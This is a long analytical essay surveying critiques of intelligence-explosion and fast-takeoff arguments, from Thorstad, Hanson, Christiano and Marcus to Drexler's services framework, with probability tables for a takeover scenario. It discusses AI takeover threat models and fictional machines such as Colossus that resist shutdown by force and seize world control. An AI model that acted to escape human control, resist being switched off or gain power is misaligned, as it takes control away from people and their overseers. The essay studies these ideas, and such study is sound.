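In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that the burden of proof is high because such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he thinks Bostrom's evidence is poor. To get this curve, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, falls as the AI improves. To support this assumption, he supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in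 line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) plus better software, while the effort going into them stayed about the same. But the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Ord, who takes intelligence explosions seriously, also finds that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are cleverer and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but the growth in crop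 yields fell by 15 per cent.

Thorstad thinks ideas would be just as hard to find if AI did the research, except that AI could more easily master a growing body of knowledge. He is probably right that ideas would keep getting harder to find, but progress could continue if the number of researchers grew fast enough to compensate. Moore's law shows how. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown about five times faster than it needed to. This corresponds to returns to research, r, of about 5, far above the threshold of 1 at which progress begins to accelerate.

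For this to work with AI, better technology has to supply proportionally more research effort. Thorstad also doubts this, because in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

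This objection applies whoever does the research, but it depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady growth in Elo points is exponential growth in odds. The relevant measure for recursive self-improvement is how much useful research an AI can do, which a chess rating doesn't show. Cheaper copies of an AI would also add to that research, even if none were more intelligent.

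Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the other tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This limit would matter more if AIs did the research, because the steps they couldn't speed up would come to take nearly all the time. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, similarly predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that adding more agents and computing power will bring more and more waste and repetition.

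But a tenfold limit would still allow ten years of progress in one year. Bottlenecks of this size are a good argument against a takeoff of a few days, but a much weaker one against a takeoff of a year or two. People, and presumably AIs, also look for ways around bottlenecks. As Yudkowsky told Chollet, the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) searches hard for a shortage of training data that would stop progress from accelerating, and concludes that such shortages would only slow it down.

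Thorstad's last reason is that every growth process eventually meets physical limits. Engineers already make transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. No AI could remove these limits, but they support Thorstad's case only if they are close. Yudkowsky compares the argument from limits to saying that a supernova is harmless because it isn't infinitely hot. Thorstad suggests that we may already be close to the best possible algorithms. That looks unlikely so far, given the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

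Thorstad makes a strong case against infinite growth and against a takeoff that lasts days. His case is weaker against a limited burst of progress, and he acknowledges that ideas becoming harder to find may not threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

### The people who choose the questions

Human judgement could itself be one of the bottlenecks. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, discussed it in "Iron Makes Iron", an essay of November 2026 for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He separates two processes that people often call by the same name:

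- Weak recursion: a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software.
- Strong recursion: a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own.

Weak recursion is normal in the history of technology, but strong recursion has, as far as Ball knows, never happened. Even people don't do it, because parents don't design better brains for their children. Ball was responding to a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He asks "who, exactly, is doing the specifying", and suspects it is usually human researchers following goals set by human managers. He therefore sees plenty of evidence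 for weak recursion and almost none for strong.

The distinction is useful for deciding who is in control, but less useful for predicting speed. If AI takes over half the work of building a new model and does its share almost instantly, development takes half as long. If it takes over 99 per cent, development takes a hundredth as long, even though people may still choose every goal. Both cases are weak recursion by Ball's definition. Iron never took over 99 per cent of a smith's work, so the history of iron is a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over that much of its own development.

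Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, but he supports independent evaluators inside the largest companies and says that companies should never let AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. He writes in a personal capacity, though his employer would have a lot to lose from a ban.

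Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* why the human part of the work might be hard to automate. Many recent gains in coding and mathematics come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's answers. No program can check in the same way whether a research question is worth asking, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to choosing questions.

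Salvaggio also worries about what would happen if AI systems worked mainly from one another's output. Agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and he compares the result to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. He cites an early test in which AI agents did the engineering for a research project but chose poor hypotheses and didn't start again when an approach failed.

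There are two good replies to Salvaggio. First, people can go on choosing the questions while AI does the rest, which would still make research much faster. Second, AI research is easier to check than most sciences. Researchers can test whether a new training method improves a score, and an AI could learn something about good research questions by seeing which of its ideas worked. But each lesson would require an experiment, and researchers would still have to decide whether the test measured anything important. The poor judgement of present-day agents is good evidence that people are still needed in the loop, though it is only weak evidence about how long that will last.

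### One project or the whole economy

Even a very fast self-improvement loop need not leave one project far ahead of everyone else. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, and again in a live debate in 2011. Hanson objects to what he calls a local explosion. In his description of the typical case, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture, and the team and its AI then rapidly pull ahead.

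Hanson mainly asks how one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when everyone else is also trying hard to innovate. He thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, so nobody can improve it in one place. Industry, similarly, needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who had heard it was coming might have imagined a blacksmith forging it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, with an occasional big one.

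Hanson also looks at who gained from earlier transitions. The first modern humans replaced almost all their rivals. The first farmers contributed only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population in several regions he studied, because the locals learned to farm too. The Industrial Revolution made Western Europe rich, but Hanson estimates that it increased the region's share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5. With each transition, other people found it easier to copy the pioneers or trade with them, so he expects the next one to be less unequal than a takeover by one AI would require.

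In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected that putting the human brain, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category nearly assumes the conclusion. He argued that farming and industry changed what people did but left the human brain, which did all the inventing, the same, while an AI that redesigned itself would change what does the inventing.

Earlier in the debate, Hanson had asked why a self-improving AI should do better than a self-improving team of people, such as the one led by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart set out to build tools that would make people better at intellectual work, including building more such tools. His ideas were important, but his team never became radically more productive than others, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

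Yudkowsky replied that the effect of an improvement depends on how much of a team's performance it touches. If tools account for 5 per cent of performance, making them 50 per cent better improves the team by only 2.5 per cent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the same improvement affects half of performance, the gain is 25 per cent. Engelbart's team could copy and paste faster, but it couldn't improve the part of the brain that has ideas. Hanson thought this argument left out most of what economists know about growth. Economies contain many loops in which one thing speeds up another, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth rather than an explosion.

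Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described present-day AI very well. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a deep insight, working in a basement, but the leading models come from companies with enormous computing budgets. Most of the models' knowledge comes from text that millions of people wrote, which fits Hanson's view that a mind depends more on its content than on its design. But Hanson expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks much too slow. He also expected progress to come from hundreds of specialised skills, whereas developers now use one general training method to improve many skills at once. With a few very large companies in the lead, his question about a tiny project has become less relevant, but it is still fair to ask how far one of those companies could get ahead of the others.

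### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" defines a slow, or gradual, takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People would see several years of extraordinary growth before growth became even faster.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy. World output grows at about 3 per cent a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. China grew at about 10 per cent a year in its fastest decades, when it was catching up with richer countries whose technology it could adopt. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would come before it.

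Christiano's main argument is that many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world overnight, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely valuable and would have started to change the economy. Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution seems to count against this, because a fairly small change in the brain took our ancestors from ape-like abilities to technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science. AI developers are trying to produce useful systems at every stage, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain until the last moment.

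In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that the four-year doubling would happen. He argued that laws, customs and slow industries could keep AI from changing most of the economy until very late, so AI might become superintelligent in a laboratory while economic growth still looked ordinary. This is a weakness in using output to define takeoff. If businesses adopt AI slowly, people get less of the economic warning that Christiano expects, even if AI improves gradually.

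### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" on slow adoption. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control of them. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. A laboratory can announce a better model every few months, but building a reliable product takes longer, and a hospital or a bank may need years to change its rules, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

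Electric power is the best precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

The obvious reply is that recursive self-improvement doesn't require hospitals and banks to adopt AI quickly. AI companies develop the methods and products and use them in their own research, and they are probably the fastest adopters in the world. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit their revenue and perhaps their access to real-world data, but it wouldn't directly stop them from using a better model to help build the next one. A sufficiently capable AI might also make adoption easier by learning an organisation's existing procedures, as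 a new employee does.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable, and that their view doesn't depend on slow progress in AI capabilities. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast takeoff. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI, roughly an AI that could do practically everything people can do. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within the next few years. This leaves them disagreeing mainly about whether such a system is close and how quickly people would put it to use.

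### What each critic accepts

Almost none of these critics deny that the self-improvement loop exists. Chollet came closest in 2017, when he wrote that no AI could develop an AI greater than itself, but he still believed that civilisation as a whole was improving itself. Salvaggio doubts that present systems could run the loop without people, and Ball sees almost no sign that they have begun to. Better research agents could change either judgement without refuting Thorstad's claims about growth.

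Thorstad and, in his later writing, Chollet accept that AI can improve AI but argue that the process would not stay fast for long. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that its effects on society would not be fast. They also reject the fast-takeoff story's usual ending, because they expect people and institutions to keep control of AI as it spreads.

Hanson, though known as a gradualist, thinks the next great transition could make the world economy double in about a month, much faster than anything in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. He rejects the idea that one small project will outrun everyone else and take over the world. Ball also accepts that progress may soon become very fast, but denies that it has to lead to human disempowerment.

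Christiano accepts the self-improvement loop, expects it to become extremely fast, and fears that people could lose control of the result. The takeoff he expects is gradual only in that a few very strange years would come before the end of it, giving people a chance to act.

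## The criticism that one story crowds out the others

Someone can believe that an intelligence explosion is possible and still object that it takes up too much of people's thinking about advanced AI. Michael Wulfsohn came to this objection by noticing the problem in himself. In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), an essay for the research project AI Impacts, he describes how one picture of the future took over his thinking although he had never thought it likely.

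### The god scenario

In the god scenario, an intelligence explosion suddenly produces a superintelligent machine, probably within a few decades. People can't imagine its abilities, let alone counter them, so it has complete power over humanity. The most important task is therefore to make sure beforehand that its values match ours. If people succeed, the machine saves them. Otherwise, they go extinct or suffer something worse. The scenario combines self-improvement, speed and total power, and excludes futures with only one or two of them.

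If asked, Wulfsohn would have put the probability of all this at much less than 50 per cent. Yet the alternatives felt much less real to him. He acknowledged that people might keep direct control of a superintelligent machine, that human-level AI might take hundreds of years, or that AI might move slowly from human level to superintelligence, but he didn't want these possibilities to be true and rarely thought about them.

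He gives several reasons for this. He liked science fiction, and whenever he tried to dismiss the scenario as fiction, he couldn't rule out any of its main parts. He also valued intelligence highly and based much of his self-esteem on his own, so the thought of a vastly greater intelligence terrified and thrilled him. A video of a dog barking at its reflection made him think of how helpless people might become. He had first read about superintelligence in an engaging blog post, he knew that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried, and his job had accustomed him to unlikely but serious threats. Most of these reasons, such as his enjoyment of science fiction, are not evidence that the scenario is likely, and his failure to find a flaw in it is only weak evidence.

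Wulfsohn moved away from the scenario gradually. He began to study AI safety as a global public good (something that benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it, like a stable climate), which made him think concretely about other futures. He came to believe he could be more useful in those futures, so he wanted them to be more likely. A special report in *The Economist* moderated his views even though he disagreed with most of its arguments. Conversations with Katja Grace, Robin Hanson and others at AI Impacts helped him imagine more possibilities. He also noticed that Musk wanted to connect brains to computers and that OpenAI was pursuing goals that made little sense if the god scenario was the only future that mattered. He could either decide that Musk and OpenAI were misguided or think harder about the other futures.

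Wulfsohn escaped partly by replacing one wish with another, and he admits that his wishes may have influenced his estimates. He still considers the god scenario a real possibility that people should prepare for.

He suspects that many people in AI safety have had the same experience. It could lead them to make bad decisions, though he says he has no grounds for concluding that it has. A scenario that most people find bizarre could also alienate the public and the policymakers whose help the field needs for funding, regulation and international agreements. But the scenario's appeal also brings people into the field, as it did with him.

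This is one person's introspection, and Wulfsohn ends by asking readers for more cases. But a survey of probabilities would miss the error he describes, because he could give a sensible estimate whenever he stopped to make one, and the scenario affected what he thought about the rest of the time.

Critics who call the story stereotyped can mean three different things:

- The plot is fixed: one system rises suddenly and conquers the world.
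- Vivid detail makes the story feel more probable than it is.
- Attention and policy follow the story, so people neglect other outcomes.

A critic needs different evidence to show that writers tell only one story than to show that they overestimate its probability. A writer could tell a single story and estimate its probability correctly, or tell many different stories and overestimate the probability of every one.

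### One machine and one decisive moment

In a 2024 article for Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee compares forecasts of AI catastrophe with film scripts. He begins with *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's codebreaking. At its climax, Turing realises in a bar that German messages repeat common phrases, races back to his machine and breaks the code in less than three minutes. Codebreakers of the time knew this trick well, and Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their methods. The film also shows about six mathematicians designing, building and running the machine, whereas thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and hundreds of workers in several factories built the machines.

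Lee sees the same simplifications in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, starting with the sudden moment when an AI begins to improve itself. He points out that AI had already begun to help build AI without any such turning point. In Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, he counted more than 30 places where Meta had used Llama models to filter or produce training data. He thought AI might write 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the code for new models within a few years, and he expected no clear moment when it took over the job.

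He was largely right about the code, but he also argued that handing over the rest of the work wouldn't necessarily bring a sudden jump in productivity, because AI would already be doing most of it. That reasoning fails if AI does its share almost instantly. Raising that share from 50 to 55 per cent would then make the work go about 11 per cent faster, but raising it from 95 to 99 per cent would make it go five times as fast. One of Lee's readers similarly commented that recursive self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when AI takes over the last few human bottlenecks. A steady handover could therefore end in a sharp acceleration, even if nobody could say exactly when it began.

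Lee also thinks that stories of AI doom leave out most of the labour of developing AI. The Llama 2 paper credits about 170 people and the Llama 3.1 paper credits 736, so Meta's team grew as the company made more use of AI. He concludes that future models will still need large human teams and months of work. The figures are good evidence about 2024, though a growing team may also reflect growing investment. The current case for a fast takeoff does include this labour, but Chan and colleagues expect millions of copies of an AI to do it.

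The last simplification is that the story has only one machine. Companies sell access to many separate copies of a model, and Lee thinks this would limit the power of any one of them. People lose to the best chess program when they play alone, but would have a much fairer fight with the help of an equally good program. Similarly, they could ask their own AI assistants for help against an AI that was trying to take over. Lee expects companies to keep running many copies because a single copy can't use all the world's computers efficiently, just as sixty men can't take one second to dig a hole that one man digs in sixty. This is a good reason to expect many copies, but it gives weaker support to the idea that they would oppose one another, since they could share the same faults.

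Lee's article also contains evidence that the plot isn't fixed. He notes that Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, two other writers on AI risk, imagine people creating billions of AI systems that gradually become richer and more powerful than humans. Bostrom devotes a chapter of his book to worlds with several competing powers, and Christiano worries about losing control even though he expects a gradual takeoff. The complaint about a fixed plot fits popular accounts and the most famous part of Bostrom's book much better than the specialist literature as a whole.

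### The same story in fiction

The conquest story is older than the computer. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), a study of AI in popular culture, begins with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which artificial workers rebel against their human masters. Later versions include HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the military system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Goode finds that all these stories have a tipping point after which people no longer control what they have made.

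Two stories from the mid-1960s, published at about the same time as Good's argument, come close to the god scenario. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", engineers use satellites to link the world's telephone exchanges. One night every telephone on earth rings at once, because the network has become a mind. Like a baby, it starts to play with whatever it can reach, including banks and weapons, and by the time the engineers think of switching off the satellites, they no longer can. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two machines begin exchanging simple arithmetic but soon move on to mathematics beyond anything people know. When the governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles until they restore it. Colossus ends up ruling the world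 and orders people to build a more powerful successor.

Most of these stories end like the god scenario, with machines conquering people, but don't begin with AI improving AI. Clarke's network doesn't design a better network, and Čapek's robots don't even know how to make more robots. Of the older stories, *Colossus* comes closest to Good's chain of machines. In the film *Her* (2013), the AIs do upgrade themselves, but they outgrow people and leave. The resemblance to fiction is therefore mainly in the conquest, and it isn't a reason to doubt that AI can improve AI.

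The resemblance to films isn't evidence against conquest either. Lee, who stresses the comparison with films, calls it silly to dismiss a forecast because it sounds like science fiction, since talking computers and self-driving cars sounded like science fiction a generation ago. Ideas have also passed from science into fiction, as when Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001*.

The resemblance may explain why people remember the story so easily. Audiences like a single villain, a small cast and a decisive moment, so writers include them whether or not real events usually have them. When a forecast has the same features, a reader should ask for the reason behind each. Sometimes there is one, as when Bostrom argues for a single winner from how far ahead a project would be if takeoff lasted only a week. Goode adds that evocative stories are useful because a subject as technical as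 AI needs them to draw the public into the debate.

### The probability of a detailed story

Adding a detail to a story can make it seem more probable, although it can never actually make it so. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

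In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies this to *AI 2027*, which he thinks persuades people with the techniques of a thriller. He says *AI 2027* should have estimated a probability for each step and multiplied them. The table does this for a simplified god scenario. The numbers are invented, and each is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

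| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research within twenty years | 70% | 70% |
| Years of progress then take only months | 50% | 35% |
| One project gets far ahead of the others | 50% | 17.5% |
| Its AI has goals that conflict with people's | 50% | 8.8% |
| People don't notice or correct this in time | 60% | 5.3% |
| The AI gains control of the world | 50% | 2.6% |

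Each step is at least 50% likely, but the whole story has only about a 1 in 38 chance of coming true. If a writer adds the year it happens and the company where it starts, and each guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, the story's chance falls to about 1 in 3,800. Many readers would still find the longer version more convincing.

Marcus gets a far smaller number, about 1 in 26 billion, by supposing that the scenario depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5 per cent chance. He considers 5 per cent generous and says he assumes independence for simplicity, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. For example, an AI that can do all AI research is much more likely than today's systems to be good at strategy. If the first condition has a 5 per cent chance, and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones are met, the result is 1 in 2,560, which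 is ten million times higher. Marcus also concedes that a delay in one step would push back the whole timeline. His calculation is therefore mainly an argument against the scenario's dates, though he thinks some of the steps may never happen.

Careful forecasters can make the same mistake. In August 2015, Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that an estimate was bad, but a candidate who survives the early stages is usually more likely to survive the later ones. Yudkowsky calls overlooking this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it can make almost any event look improbable if someone divides the event into enough stages.

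An outcome can also be more likely than any one story that leads to it, because the chances of the steps within a story multiply, while the chances of separate routes to the outcome add up. Suppose the sudden takeover in the table has a 2.6 per cent chance, people gradually handing control to many AI systems has a 3 per cent chance, and a small group using AI to seize power permanently has another 3 per cent chance. If no more than one of these can happen, the chance that most people lose control of their future is 8.6 per cent. Adding details to any one story makes that story less likely but doesn't change the overall chance of the outcome.

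A writer can use a detailed scenario to illustrate a class of outcomes without expecting the details to come true. Such a scenario doesn't always crowd out others, and sometimes it prompts people to write them. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as hoping that people would find it concrete enough to call wrong and would "write their own thing". Lunt thought *AI 2027* was way off and published his own predictions. *Slopworld 2035: the dangers of mediocre AI* offers another alternative, in which companies replace skilled workers with AI that isn't very good. It describes this outcome as very unlikely too, but in some ways more likely than the typical doomsday story.

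Adding up the routes to bad outcomes is a good answer to Marcus's arithmetic, but anyone who does this must also add up the many routes to good outcomes. And if the total danger comes from three routes, people should prepare for all three. A plan for shutting down one rogue system would do little to stop a society from gradually handing its decisions to thousands of obedient systems.

### What people neglect

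Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that some dangers get more attention than they deserve because they have charisma. Conservationists see the same problem with animals, as people care about the Siberian tiger and forget the sandy blind mole-rat. Among threats to humanity, Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet to the tiger and consider climate change closer to the mole-rat. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for the others.

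Agar and Vilaça distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence and worrying more for any other reason. After the television series *The Last of Us*, many people wondered whether a fungus could wipe out humanity. The series contained no evidence that it could, and the fungi that inspired it don't infect mammals. Agar and Vilaça think ChatGPT gave people a real reason to worry somewhat more about AI, but that films have added to the worry. They recommend "imagination insurance", which means collecting possible causes of extinction from as many people and cultures as possible before deciding which ones matter.

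This is sensible advice, but Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can't show that people worry about it too much, because people can worry about a danger for bad reasons and still not worry enough.

The idea of a finite pool of worry is easier to test. If it is right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

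In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in one experiment they slightly increased it. In a different experiment, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the result just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. A larger experiment three weeks later found no such effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements, not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as support for the view in its title. That goes a little too far, since failing to find a trade-off doesn't show that worries reinforce one another.

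Reading five headlines once is also very different from growing up with the *Terminator* films, and people's opinions don't determine how governments spend money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Their study also didn't test Wulfsohn's complaint. He had found that the god scenario displaced other futures with advanced AI, while they asked whether thoughts of extinction displace thoughts of present harms.

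People who study AI think that some stories are missing. In 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars complained that most stories present AI as either a solution to everything or a menace, and they wanted more stories about everyday uses and what people hope for from AI. The interviews record what these experts believe about the stories in circulation, but the researchers did not count the stories themselves.

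### Whether policy follows the story

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three stories that compete to influence AI policy. They chose one text for each:

- MIRI's *The Problem* warns that superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity unless governments cooperate to stop or strictly control its development.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, promises abundance if governments leave technology and markets alone.
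- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts present injustice first and asks researchers to work with the communities that AI harms.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They think this leads policymakers to overlook more flexible approaches, such as monitoring AI systems in use and adjusting the rules as problems appear. "Deterministic" seems too strong, since MIRI would have no reason to call for an international off switch if it thought nobody could change the outcome. But the comparison shows that each text relies heavily on one turning point and one kind of remedy.

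The differences between recent American and European policies count against the idea that a single story controls policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order placed special duties on developers who used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, which fits a fear of very capable future systems. The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on risky uses, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critics of present harms helped to shape it. In 2025, the Trump administration began to treat regulation as an obstacle in a race for leadership, a view close to Andreessen's. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the stories reach policymakers, so the similarities between the stories and the policies may have other causes.

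Other evidence is also mixed. *WHO and artificial intelligence* cites research that found policy documents contain both dramatic accounts of AI and modest ones about particular applications, but it says that academic and public debate mostly concentrates on the dramatic ones. The story also does not always persuade lawmakers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

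O'Sullivan makes a political version of this criticism in his *Noema* essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that the story benefits the companies that build AI. When their executives warn of extinction, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, which helps them raise money and escape democratic control. When they say that superintelligence is inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it. Meanwhile, software already dictates the movements of warehouse workers, and poorly paid moderators look at traumatic images so that AI can learn to filter them. O'Sullivan would rather see citizens' assemblies decide on uses such as facial recognition, unions inspect the software that manages their members, and Indigenous peoples govern their own data.

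O'Sullivan makes a good point that predictions can help to fulfil themselves. Investors fund AI companies because they expect superintelligence, and their money makes it more likely. Marcus similarly thinks that *AI 2027*, though meant to slow the race between companies, helps them attract investment and feeds the rivalry between the United States and China. Neither measures the size of these effects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for the investment: ChatGPT made people excited about AI, and the resulting boom made others afraid of it.

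The truth of a prediction also doesn't depend on who profits from it. MIRI also predicts superintelligence, and it wants to stop the companies from building it.

### How much attention the worst case deserves

A person can think the god scenario unlikely and still give it more attention than anything else, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The philosopher Huw Price defends this attitude in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), his reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks. His main argument is the risk-management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

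Applying Price's rule still requires an estimate of the probability. If the god scenario has a 2.6 per cent chance and would kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is about 210 million lives, more than enough to justify serious preparation. With Marcus's 1 in 26 billion, the expected loss is about a third of one life. Agar and Vilaça point out that the laws of physics also permit an alien fleet to arrive in 2030, and nobody should spend much time preparing for that. But an intelligence explosion has detailed arguments and some measurements in its favour, although some of them are weak. They seem enough to show that 1 in 26 billion is far too low, though they don't establish any particular percentage.

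The best use of the next hour of thought depends on how much that hour would help, which a large expected loss alone doesn't show. Suppose a thousand researchers are already studying how to stop a sudden takeover and ten are studying how to stop people from gradually giving up control. An eleventh person in the smaller group may well do more good than a thousand-and-first in the larger one, even if the gradual danger is less likely. Wulfsohn reasoned similarly when he decided he might be more useful in futures other than the god scenario.

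For this reason, the complaint about neglect is stronger than the other two. Specialists have already described different versions of the story, and forecasters can correct for its vividness by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each route to the outcome and adding up the routes. But neither practice makes anyone work out what to do if AI becomes superintelligent and doesn't take over. People would then have to decide who owns what it produces and whether digital minds have rights, and a plan for avoiding extinction doesn't answer either question. The complaint is plausible, but nobody in this debate has counted how much research goes to each kind of future, so the extent of the neglect is unknown.

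## Futures in which superintelligence changes society without conquest

A few writers have described in some detail how superintelligence might change a society without conquering it. Some assume the fast self-improvement that Good and Bostrom expected, while others assume only steady progress and cheap computers. These futures can still be bad. In one, people could end up unable to afford food even though no machine attacks them.

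### Many services and no single machine

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI could improve AI explosively, but he denies that a single machine with aims of its own has to do it. His argument has three steps:

1. As AI advances, developers will be able to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
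3. Developers will therefore be able to automate and speed up all of AI research.

None of the jobs in AI research needs an all-round mind, so separate programs can do them and pass on the results. AI technology as a whole then improves recursively. Drexler thinks this is the shortest route to an intelligence explosion, because putting an entire research laboratory into one self-transforming agent would be harder and wouldn't make the research better.

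At the end of this process, people would have what he calls comprehensive AI services, programs that perform practically any task on request, including creating new services. His slogan in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, was that the comprehensive range of services provides the generality in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Seizing more computers would only make it slower and more expensive. Drexler draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that it finishes in a second, and it would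 have little reason to seek power or protect itself.

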